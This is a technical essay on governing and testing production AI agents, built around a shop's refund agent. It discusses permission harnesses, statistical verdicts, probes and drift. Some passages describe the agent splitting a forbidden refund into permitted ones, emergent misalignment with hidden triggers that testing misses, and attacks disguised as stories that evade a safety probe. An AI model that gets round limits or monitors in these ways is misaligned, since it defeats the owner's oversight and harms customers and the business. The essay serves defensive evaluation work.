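*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) divides control into five planes. The reasoning plane decides whether an action is allowed, given who delegated the task and what has happened in the session. The other four carry out that decision in the network, the identity system, the machines and the data stores. Besides allowing or denying an action, the reasoning plane can pause it, alter it, defer it, pass it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions or undo a completed action.

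In this design, agents can't gain permissions through delegation. An agent's authority is the intersection of the permissions along the delegation chain, so a helper can't make a refund that the refund agent couldn't make itself. Tallam says the architecture "governs delegated action, not model behavior". Hidden instructions in a customer's message may change the model's requests, but the harness still enforces the same permissions.

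Tallam tested the core of the decision software, which handled shrinking permissions correctly in every trial and took a few microseconds per decision, so speed is no reason to reject such checks. Tallam argues for the architecture's guarantees but doesn't prove them, and leaves testing the full system with a live agent to future work. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) describe working software that also separates what the model proposes from what the host program authorises, but they say they offer no formal guarantees.

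The lack of trials matters less here than it would for a claim about behaviour, because anyone can verify a guard by reading it. The assumptions behind the guard are a bigger worry. Schneider notes that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has identified every way to send one, including some deep in the system. None of these evaluations shows how often teams miss a route in practice.

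The approval step has a weakness too, because a busy shop may be tempted to let a second model approve large refunds. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports on 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, they failed together on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap significantly. The harness can guarantee that a large refund waits for approval, but not that the approver will judge it correctly.

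### Splitting a refund

Suppose a customer demands €600, the refund tool rejects the request, and the model then issues four refunds of €150. Each refund is within the limit, but the customer has received €600 that nobody approved. If permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result, the guard may seem to fix nothing useful.

Tallam regards such sequences as the main new risk that agents bring, and criticises existing policy software for judging each request in isolation. Bhardwaj's contracts have a similar limitation, since Bhardwaj and colleagues describe the evaluator as stateless, able to judge any turn without the earlier ones. It would catch the split refund only if the input for each turn included the total so far.

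The natural reply is that the shop chose the wrong rule. It wanted to limit what it pays out on an order, and it wrote a limit on single payments. If r₁, r₂, …, rₙ are the refunds on an order, the rule should be

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ 200, unless a person has approved more.

This is still a safety property, because the violation occurs at a definite point, the second payment of €150. Basin and colleagues (2012) note that Schneider's monitors can enforce access rules that depend on history. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes a more general framework, "Policies on Paths", which treats every compliance rule as a deterministic function of the agent's whole execution record.

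This reply works, at least for the splits somebody has thought of. But the new rule needs more information than the old one, which needed only the request and the list of approvals.

The harness now has to keep a running total for each order. Schneider allows that a monitor may need ever more memory to keep a running sum, but thinks real policies need little, and one total per order takes little memory. Where the total is stored matters more, because a customer can come back next week. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that safety arguments about a single session fail once earlier sessions can affect later ones. The harness therefore has to read the total from the shop's payment records, not from the conversation.

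Simultaneous requests can also get around the rule. If €150 is requested in each of two conversations about the same order at the same moment, the tool may read a total of zero both times and pay both. The tool has to lock the order while it reads the total and makes the payment, so the second request waits.

The refund tool also needs a rule for when the payment database doesn't respond. If it treats a missing total as zero, the limit disappears whenever the database fails. In Song's case study with no language model, a program that allocated electricity among data centres made the same mistake. It treated a missing record as zero capacity and reported a 200 kW shortage that the evidence didn't support. The safe choice is to refuse the refund when the total is missing, although this means that a database failure stops all refunds.

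Finally, the shop must decide what counts toward the limit. A limit per order does not stop a customer who makes false claims on five orders. A limit per customer catches that, but it also holds up an honest family returning three faulty items at €80 each. Vouchers and free replacements may also need to count. Each extension sends more honest customers to a person for approval, and no formula determines how many of these delays the shop should accept.

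Even the best version of the rule lets the agent pay €200 on an order for which no refund was due. Over 10,000 orders, a per-order limit guarantees only that unapproved refunds stay below about €2 million in total. A daily cap of €5,000 on all refunds would set a much tighter bound, but once the agent reached it, customers with valid claims would have to wait until the next day.

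## Why a learned model's behaviour cannot be read from its structure

The refund tool limits how much the agent can pay, but the model still determines which customers get the money. Suppose the shop sells kettles, and its owner installs a copy of the agent in a second shop, which sells fitted kitchens under the same refund policy. Both copies have the same code, prompt and weights (the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds to any text).

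Most complaints about kettles are simple, because a kettle either works or doesn't. Complaints about kitchens more often involve late parts, split deliveries and a discount spread over twelve items. Suppose the agent applies the policy wrongly in 2% of simple cases and 20% of complicated ones. If 90% of the kettle shop's cases are simple, its error rate is

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 3.8%.

If only half of the kitchen shop's cases are simple, its error rate is

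0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 11%.

The kettle shop meets its target of 95% correct decisions, and the kitchen shop misses it badly. But every structural check gives the same result for both copies. ArchUnit builds the same graph, the weights have the same hash, and the release manifests list the same parts. An inspector with full access to both programs but none to the customers couldn't tell which shop had the problem.

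### Behavioural properties depend on the inputs

The target for refund decisions is a behavioural property, a property of what the agent does across the inputs it meets. Let D(x) be the share of a shop's messages that are of kind x, and let e(x) be the probability that the agent handles such a message wrongly. (It is a probability because the model may answer the same message differently on different runs.) The error rate is

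R(D) = Σ D(x) · e(x),

summed over all kinds of message, and the target is R(D) ≤ 0.05. The weights, prompt and harness determine e, while the customers determine D. Nobody can say whether the agent meets the target without saying whose messages it will receive. The definition of the €200 limit needs no D, because the limit holds for every message.

Nobody can read e for each kind of message off a model's several billion weights. If a team could, new customers would cause little trouble, because the team could count the kitchen shop's messages and work out the rate, as in the example. In practice, a team tries a few hundred messages, measures how often the agent fails on them, and infers the rest. The coverage premise, that the cases a check inspects settle the ones it does not, depends on whether that inference is sound.

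### One change, many effects

Engineers noticed long before today's language models that learned systems are hard to inspect piece by piece. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described this as "changing anything changes everything". When a model combines many input signals, a change in one may change how the model uses all the others, so the team can't improve or test one signal on its own.

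*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes how one training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data (examples kept back from training) but behave differently in use. Their training may differ only in the random numbers it started from. A good score on the held-out data therefore doesn't establish which of these models the team has.

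Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further for a short period on one narrow task, could change its conduct in areas unrelated to the task. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and follows it up. In the original experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code. In each example, the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without being asked to and without warning the user. The researchers then asked the model unrelated questions, such as how to make a quick buck. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, with harmful advice or praise for Nazis, and the rate rose to 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

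In one control, fine-tuning on secure answers to the same requests did not have this effect. In the other, fine-tuning on the insecure code did not seem to have it either when the users had requested the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model fine-tuned on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

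This could happen to a shop by accident. The shop might fine-tune its refund agent's model on old customer chats to teach it the house style, and some of those chats might contain wrong advice about returns. The team would test the style, and probably the advice about returns, but it would have less reason to test what the model now tells a customer whose gas hob smells odd.

Dubiński and colleagues show that diluting the bad examples with good ones can fail to prevent misalignment, and that wider testing can fail to detect it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. It also gave none when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A tester who didn't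 know about the fish recipes would have had no reason to ask about fishing.

The same thing happened with code. When 90% of the training data was insecure code and 10% was ordinary helpful chat, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned in the standard test, but the rate was 25% when the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string. The control with the security class also produced more misalignment than it first appeared to. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on that data, gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the researchers worded the questions like a teacher's request.

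Even when a test uses suitable questions, reducing the answers to one number can lose information. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They compared these profiles with the single rate that most researchers report. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical single rates, the largest difference in any one behaviour was typically 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible result. Chance variation in the test questions would account for only about a quarter of that difference.

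These results don't mean that fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour at random. In the same benchmark, the average change across all behaviours was 0.565 for the most susceptible model, Ministral-3-14B, but 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their method of fine-tuning reached less of Qwen3.8-27B. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment, and a few good examples at first seemed to cure it almost permanently. But they could misalign the model again once they matched the good answers to the bad ones in length.

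Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, go further and argue that the effect is predictable. They measured how close each test prompt was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation of text. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to produce more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and data. This is promising for checking agents, because a team could concentrate its tests on the nearest prompts. But the team would need the training data and access to the model's internals, and a team using a provider's model usually has neither. Li and colleagues also averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, so individual prompts are probably harder to predict than the correlation suggests.

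### Rice's theorem and load tests

An architect could object that nobody can reliably read the behaviour of ordinary programs from their text either. Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem to that effect in 1953.

Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input, not on how the program is written. Such a property is trivial if all programs have it or none do. The theorem is that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial property of this kind.

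No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever outputs a refund above €200. Suppose one could. For any program Q and input w, we could write a new program that runs Q on w and then outputs a refund of €900. The new program outputs a refund above €200 exactly when Q finishes, so the algorithm could decide whether any program finishes on any input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

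The second half of the objection is that architects already accept fitness functions whose results depend on inputs. A load test sends simulated traffic to a system and measures its performance, but a website that serves 1,000 simulated shoppers promptly may still fail when 1,000 real ones all search at once. Two identical copies of an ordinary web shop, one busy and one quiet, will have different response times, so the thought experiment works without any learned model. In the 2025 Thoughtworks podcast, Ford classed the throughput of Parsons's production line as a capability. But retooling for each new product slows the line, so its throughput depends on the mix of orders. If architects accept this dependence for throughput, they can presumably accept it for refund decisions.

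Most of this is right. By the definition above, the target of sending 95% of replies within ten seconds is as much a behavioural property as the target for correct refunds.

Rice's theorem, though, is not enough to support the objection. It rules out a single algorithm that works for every program, but people can still verify particular programs, especially those written to be easy to follow. Anyone can confirm in a minute that the guard in the refund tool works. The theorem also doesn't apply to the ArchUnit rule, which concerns the calls in the compiled code rather than the function the code computes, so two programs can compute the same function even though only one breaks the rule.

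The theorem also does not explain why language models are hard to check. A model with a limit on the length of its input and output is a finite machine, so in principle a team could run it on every possible input and record the results. In practice there are too many inputs, and no shortcut through them is known. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens.

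### What difference remains

Load tests do have a shortcut. Response time depends mainly on a few variables that engineers know in advance, such as the number of requests per second, their size and the amount of stored data. It also depends on them in a regular way. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, and one server can handle μ per second on average. The average response time is then

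1 / (μ − λ) seconds.

If μ is 100, a request takes 20 milliseconds on average at 50 requests per second, 100 milliseconds at 90, and one second at 99. Real systems are messier, but one that passes a test at 90 requests per second will nearly always pass at 50 of the same kind, so a test at one load also covers lighter loads.

Nobody knows how to put complaints in a comparable order. An agent that correctly settles a dispute over a split delivery may still mishandle a complaint about a broken kettle because the customer wrote in dialect, pasted in a long email, or mentioned an unrelated subject such as fishing. The team can test each of these variables once it has thought of it, but the list of such variables is open-ended.

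Modules give engineers a second shortcut in ordinary software. In a well-built program, a change to the code that prints invoices can corrupt the tax calculation only through a call or shared data, and an engineer can look for those. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) make a similar point about whole applications in *Agent-Native Applications*. They concede that ordinary programs misbehave, but say that control flow and interfaces largely limit what those programs normally do. An agent has a much more open range of actions, which varies with context and includes some that are rare but dangerous. Fine-tuning makes it even harder to isolate the effects of a change, because it typically adjusts weights that the model uses for every message, whether about kettles or gas hobs. An engineer therefore can't rule out a side effect by showing that no path connects the two subjects.

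Both advantages are matters of degree. Some old programs are so tangled that programmers are afraid to change them, and one module can slow down another without calling it, by using too much processor time. Some learned models, by contrast, are easy to read. Suppose a credit-scoring model multiplies each of three inputs by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the weight on income is positive, a higher income raises the score of every possible applicant, which is clear from the model itself.

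Learned models therefore differ from ordinary programs in degree, although the difference is large enough to change what a sensible team does. A guarantee for every input is a different kind of claim from a rate over some distribution of inputs, and both ordinary programs and agents have properties of each kind. The coverage premise, as it stands, fails for the refund agent's decisions. If the agent handles 500 of the kettle shop's complaints correctly, that is good evidence about the kettle shop's other complaints but much weaker evidence about the kitchen shop's.

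### Could interpretability supply a structure to check?

Large models may have a structure that people haven't learned to read. Interpretability researchers look for it in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. If some of those numbers reliably indicated that a model was about to mislead somebody, a fitness function could read them much as ArchUnit reads bytecode.

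Wang and colleagues came fairly close to this in their study of bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into often interpretable components, to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. One component, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Its average change over 44 prompts separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model showed no misalignment on their behavioural test. A team could run this check after every fine-tuning, and two people who ran it would get the same number.

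Wang and colleagues caution that they already knew which misbehaviour they were looking for, and that their fine-tuning was brief. It is also unclear how far such measures carry over to other cases. Li and colleagues extracted a direction associated with misalignment from a model fine-tuned on insecure code, and another from the same model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The two directions had almost nothing in common, and removing the first from the medical model made that model more misaligned. This seems to conflict with the finding that the toxic persona worked for both code and advice. The two teams used different models and methods, which may explain the conflict, but an organisation would want to know whether they do before relying on either measure.

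Google has put a simpler kind of internal check into production. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations, that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as prompting another language model. But the simplest probe missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in very long ones.

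The reason is that this probe scores every token and takes the average. Suppose an attack consists of 50 tokens that score 10 each, every harmless token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. A 100-token prompt containing the attack averages 4.5 and sets off the alarm, but a 100,000-token prompt containing the same attack averages about −0.99 and doesn't. Kramár and colleagues fixed this with a probe that averages over short stretches of text and takes the highest result. It missed 9% of attacks in short prompts and 3% in long ones, but 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

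ArchUnit examines a program without running it, whereas a probe measures activations, which exist only while the model processes a particular text. A probe's miss rate therefore depends on which prompts people send, so it is also a behavioural property. If the shop attached a probe to every live conversation, it would not need to infer from a sample, but it would have to trust the probe on messages unlike those in the probe's training data. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* also reports that models encode the same trait differently when they play different characters, so probes may become less accurate as a model departs from its usual role.

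Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied such departures directly in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three models play 275 roles and found a direction in the activations that separates the usual helpful assistant from the other characters. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end during coding work and moved away from it when users were distressed or pressed the model about its own nature. An angry customer might conceivably have a similar effect on the refund agent. Distance from the assistant end is a rough guide to harm. It correlated with the rate of harmful replies at between 0.39 and 0.52, partly because the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant.

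Lu and colleagues then did something closer to what the refund tool does. At several layers of the model, they replaced the activations h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the direction towards the assistant, scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along it. If that position is below the threshold τ, the formula raises it to τ, and otherwise it leaves h alone. After this step the position is at least τ whatever the customer writes, which makes it a structure-fixed property in the full sense, and an ordinary test can confirm that the step is in place. But the shop cares about harmful replies, not about positions in activation space, and no theorem connects the two. In tests with prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, the step reduced their number by nearly 60% without making the models worse at other tasks. The remaining 40% got through even though the guarantee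 held every time.

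## Getting a verdict from an agent that varies between runs

The refund agent may pay the customer on one run and pass the same complaint to a person on the next, even though its code, prompt and weights are unchanged. A test that runs the complaint once can therefore pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday. This breaks the repeatability premise, that an unchanged system gets the same verdict.

Ordinary software sometimes has this problem too. Programmers call a test flaky if it both passes and fails on the same code. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a report on a testing tool of that name, cites research attributing 2–16% of test failures in large projects to flakiness. Programmers treat flakiness as a defect to remove, but in an agent some of the variation is deliberate.

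### Why the same message gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a program called the decoder turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws a token at random. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where T is the temperature, a setting that the developer can usually choose. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a support agent that can look up the order, escalate the case, ask a question or deny the request. For simplicity they treat each action as one token, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, the agent looks up the order 64% of the time and denies the request 2% of the time. At temperature 2, those figures become 45% and 8%. In a chatbot, a different token may only change the wording. In an agent,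 it can select a different tool, and the tool's result then affects everything the model does next.

A team can remove the variation caused by random sampling by fixing the seed of the random number generator, or by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the decoder always take the most probable token. Even then, the answers may vary, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of addition, which can change between runs. For example, a computer may evaluate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

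A model's scores come from very long sums. As *LLM-42* (2026) explains, a provider's server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and its graphics processors (GPUs) divide up the sums differently depending on the batch's size. The refund agent's decision can therefore depend on how busy the provider is.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, measured the effect. The lab asked a large open model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were identical. The change slowed inference, and a test workload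 on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Hardware can also change a model's output. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, but 46.64% and 46.65% on another, which made "have" the more likely word. On a short mathematics competition, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. On a set of 500 problems it was only about 1 point, so the larger figure is partly due to the short test. The variation almost disappeared when the models calculated with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

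A team that runs its own model can therefore make its outputs repeatable, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes free software for doing so. A team that uses a provider's model usually can't control the batches or hardware.

Repeatability of this kind is less useful than it seems, because it applies only to identical messages and the next customer will word the complaint differently. A test at temperature 0 also misses some of the behaviour of an agent that runs at temperature 1 in production. Hydari and Iqbal recommend fixed seeds for diagnosis, such as finding out whether a new prompt caused a failure. To assess production behaviour, they recommend measuring how often each result occurs.

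### From an output to a rate

An ordinary test asserts that the output for input x equals y. For an agent, the team can instead assert that

P(the agent handles a complaint correctly) ≥ θ,

where θ is the lowest success rate it will accept. Suppose the shop has collected several thousand difficult complaints and wants the agent to settle at least 85% of them correctly. (Its 95% target covers all complaints, most of which are easier.) The team draws 50 at random and runs the agent once on each, and it gets 45 right. That is 90%, but an agent with a true rate of 80% could do as well by luck.

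A confidence interval shows which true rates are reasonably compatible with a result. The Wilson interval, which Bhardwaj uses, contains every rate p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p̂ is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If a team repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of its intervals would contain the true rate.

The verdict follows from where the interval lies. If all of it is at or above θ, the agent passes. If all of it is below θ, the agent fails. If θ falls inside the interval, the verdict is inconclusive. For the refund agent, with 90% observed success each time, the results are:

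| Runs | Correct | 95% interval | Verdict at θ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 0.786 to 0.957 | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 0.826 to 0.945 | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | 0.851 to 0.934 | Pass |

This verdict is more repeatable than that of a single run, but it can still vary. With 200 runs, the agent needs at least 180 successes to pass. If its true success rate is exactly 90%, it will pass only about 56% of the time, and nearly all the other checks will be inconclusive. The team would need about 470 runs per check for such an agent to pass nine times out of ten. The repeatability premise therefore holds only in a weaker form, in which two checks of an unchanged agent will rarely contradict each other, but one may be inconclusive when the other is not.

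The team has to decide in advance what to do with an inconclusive verdict. Bhardwaj blocks a release that fails and refers an inconclusive one to a person. Treating an inconclusive verdict as a pass would give the team an incentive to do fewer runs, because with few enough runs almost no agent would fail.

The runs must also be independent. Suppose the team tests only ten complaints, 20 times each, and the agent always gets nine right and the tenth wrong. The result, 180 successes in 200 runs, looks like a pass, but the team has learned about only ten complaints, and the Wilson interval for nine out of ten is 0.596 to 0.982.

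### When every attempt has to succeed

An average can also hide how an agent fails. An agent that always mishandles the same tenth of complaints succeeds 90% of the time, and so does one that fails at random on a tenth of its attempts. The measure pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed, distinguishes the two. For k = 8, it averages 90% for the first agent but only 0.9⁸, or 43%, for the second.

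This matters to the shop because customers can try again. If the agent correctly refuses an invalid claim 90% of the time, a customer who submits the claim in eight separate conversations has a 57% chance of getting the money at least once.

The similarly named pass@k, which Yuan and colleagues describe as a common measure, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can generate eight solutions and keep one that works, but not the refund agent's owner, because a good decision doesn't undo earlier bad ones.

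### How many runs it takes to notice a decline

Teams often want to know whether a new version is worse than the old one. Suppose the old version's success rate is known to be 90%, and the team wants a 90% chance of noticing a fall to 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. With p₀ = 0.9 and p₁ = 0.8, the number of runs is

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²,

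which is about 100. The constants 1.645 and 1.282 correspond to the 5% and the 90%. Usually the team has to estimate the old rate from test runs as well. The formula then becomes

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²,

which gives about 210 runs for each version. The difference between the rates is squared, so small declines are much harder to detect. A fall from 90% to 88% would take about 4,200 runs per version.

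In ordinary software, a team can often save time by running only the tests that a change could affect. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out that a team can't tell from a change to an agent which test questions it will affect. The paper instead estimates the full score from part of a run, using each question's past results. The data come mainly from one company's benchmark, and the study didn't directly measure whether this shortcut catches declines.

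### Stopping early

A team can also save runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear. One method is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. To distinguish a success rate of 90% from one of 80%, the team keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each success adds ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.118, and each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.693, so one failure cancels about six successes. If the team accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a missed decline, the agent passes when the score falls to −2.25 and fails when it rises to 2.89.

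Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and five failures in a row are enough to fail. On average, the test takes about 54 runs if the true success rate is 90% or 80%, compared with about 100 for the fixed test. (The worked example in *AgentAssay* gives 52 and 34, but its formulas give about 54 for both.) If the true rate is near 85%, the average rises to about 80 runs.

Bhardwaj tested these ideas in March 2026 with 7,605 runs of five models in three scenarios: online shopping, customer support and writing code. In the main comparison, which used four of the models, a fixed test took 100 runs and the sequential test took 22, or 78% fewer. But every agent succeeded in every run, so the sequential test always stopped at the same point. The 78% reduction is therefore close to a best case, and it would be smaller for an agent that sometimes fails.

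Bhardwaj also proposes behavioural fingerprints, which reduce each run to 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and how much it cost. A statistical test then compares the average fingerprints of two versions of the agent. The test can detect a change in behaviour, but not whether the agent got better or worse. Adding fingerprints reduced the average number of runs needed only from 22 to about 20.

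The report's more striking claim is that fingerprints detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while pass/fail tests detected none. But there were no failures for a pass/fail test to find, and Bhardwaj leaves experiments with deliberately damaged agents to a later paper. Without a known change to check against, it's unclear how many of the fingerprint alarms were false.

Bhardwaj reports savings of 100% for the full system because it reaches its verdicts by rereading records of earlier runs, which requires no new model calls. This is a sensible way to check old records against a new rule, but it can't test a new version of an agent because no records of that version exist yet, as Bhardwaj acknowledges elsewhere in the report. Stored records of the old version can still halve the cost of a comparison. Bhardwaj also built the tool being tested, so an independent trial with real declines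 in performance would be more convincing.

### False alarms

A false-alarm rate of 5% is tolerable for one check but not for many. If a shop runs 50 independent checks and nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%.

A team that finds nothing behind the alarm in almost every round will soon stop investigating.

Bhardwaj applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more checks. With 50 checks, the most suspicious result raises an alarm only if a result like it would occur by chance at most 0.1% of the time, instead of 5%. This limits the chance of any false alarm in a round to 5%. At the 0.1% threshold, detecting a fall in the pass rate from a known 90% to 80% takes about 210 runs instead of 100.

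The correction covers only one round, but a continuous check keeps running new ones. A shop that tests every day would still get a false alarm about every 20 days, and looking more often would produce more of them. *CELEUS* (2026) warns that ordinary intervals may stop being valid when somebody keeps watching them and uses what they show to decide when to stop. Always-valid methods keep their guarantee however often the team looks and whenever it stops.

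One such method works like a bet against the claim that the agent succeeds at least 90% of the time. A gambler starts with €1. Each failure doubles the money, and each success multiplies it by 8/9. If the true success rate is 90%, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1,

so the gambler gains nothing on average, and a higher success rate makes the bet a losing one. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville then guarantees that the chance of ever reaching €20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. The team can check the total after every run and raise an alarm at €20, and its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

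With 50 checks, the team can set the alarm at €1,000 for each. Each check then has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever raising a false alarm, so the chance that any of the 50 does is at most 5%, even if they aren't independent. If the success rate is 80% from the start, the money typically reaches €20 after about 67 runs and €1,000 after about 156, so going from one check to 50 takes a little over twice as many runs per check.

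The weakness of this bet is that the gambler loses money while the agent works well and has almost nothing left when a decline comes. Change-detection methods address this by repeatedly starting new bets, but they occasionally raise false alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that deployed systems need such methods, for example to detect abrupt changes in safety or refusal rates.

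### Failures too rare to measure

Rare failures take many runs to rule out under any stopping rule. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs. Two hundred clean runs rule out failure rates above about 1.5%. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 clean runs, or about 47,000 runs in total if one of them fails.

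A shop with 1,000 conversations a day would have such a failure about every ten days. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run of a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 30,000 runs would cost $150,000 or more. Simple runs cost far less, but the team would have to restart the count after each change to the prompt or model. Live conversations could supply the runs in a month, but somebody would have to grade them all, and customers would suffer any failures. If even one failure in 10,000 is unacceptable, the shop should try to prevent it in the harness, as it does with refunds above €200.

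### When a check never fails

In *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, Böckeler asks whether silent sensors indicate high quality or poor detection. A team can't tell until it knows how often the check catches real faults. Suppose 10% of new versions have a serious fault, and the check raises a false alarm on 5% of the good ones. If it catches 90% of the faults, a version that passes has only about a 1% chance of being faulty. If it catches 10% of them, the chance is still 9.5%, barely below the 10% before the check.

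If a check never raises an alarm, that can be evidence that it is broken. A comparison with a 5% false-alarm rate has only a 0.6% chance of raising no alarms in 100 independent rounds, even if nothing changes. One harmless explanation is that the agent succeeds nearly every time, which leaves little variation to cause false alarms. A more worrying one, which Bhardwaj mentions as a threat to such tests, is that some providers store answers to repeated messages and send them again, so 200 runs may provide much less evidence than 200 independent runs would.

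Böckeler wants an equivalent of mutation testing for harnesses. In mutation testing, a programmer plants small faults in a program, such as changing a plus sign to a minus, and counts how many the tests catch. If a test suite passes the damaged programs, a pass from it is little evidence that a program is correct.

Bhardwaj adapts the method to agents by damaging one part at a time. The team can delete an instruction from the prompt, remove a tool or give it a misleading description, substitute an older model, or cut off part of the text the model reads. The tests catch the damage if the verdict changes, or if the success rate or some other measure of behaviour shifts by more than chance would explain. One different answer isn't enough, because an agent's results vary anyway. The mutation score is the share of damaged agents the tests catch, leaving out those whose behaviour the damage didn't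 affect.

For the refund agent, the team might delete the sentence that forbids refunds after 30 days and rerun its checks. If they still pass, the sample complaints may not include one about an old order. The model may also have inferred the rule from other instructions, in which case the deletion did no harm and the team needs to introduce a different fault. A quicker test is to run the check on finished conversations that contain wrong refunds, without changing the agent. This shows whether the check detects a bad decision, but not whether the sample complaints would lead the agent to make one.

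The limit for rare failures applies to planted faults too. If a check catches 20 out of 20, its true miss rate for faults of that kind could still be as high as 14%. Faults of other kinds are a harder problem. Bhardwaj argues that a high mutation score predicts the detection of real declines. This assumes that complicated faults usually come with simple ones that the tests can catch, which Bhardwaj says nobody has tested for agents at scale. The model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on poisonous fish recipes gives reason to doubt it, because a team is unlikely to plant a fault that appears only when a customer mentions fishing.

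## Behaviour that changes without a code change

A deployment pipeline runs its checks when somebody changes the software. But the refund agent can start to behave differently when nobody at the shop has changed anything, so nothing triggers a new check. Engineers call this drift, a change over time in a property the owner meant to keep the same. The timing premise allows for drift only if it is slow enough for monitoring to catch, so the premise depends on how good the monitoring is.

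### Changes that no commit marks

A commit, a recorded change to a program's files, usually starts the pipeline. At least four kinds of change can alter the agent's decisions without a commit.

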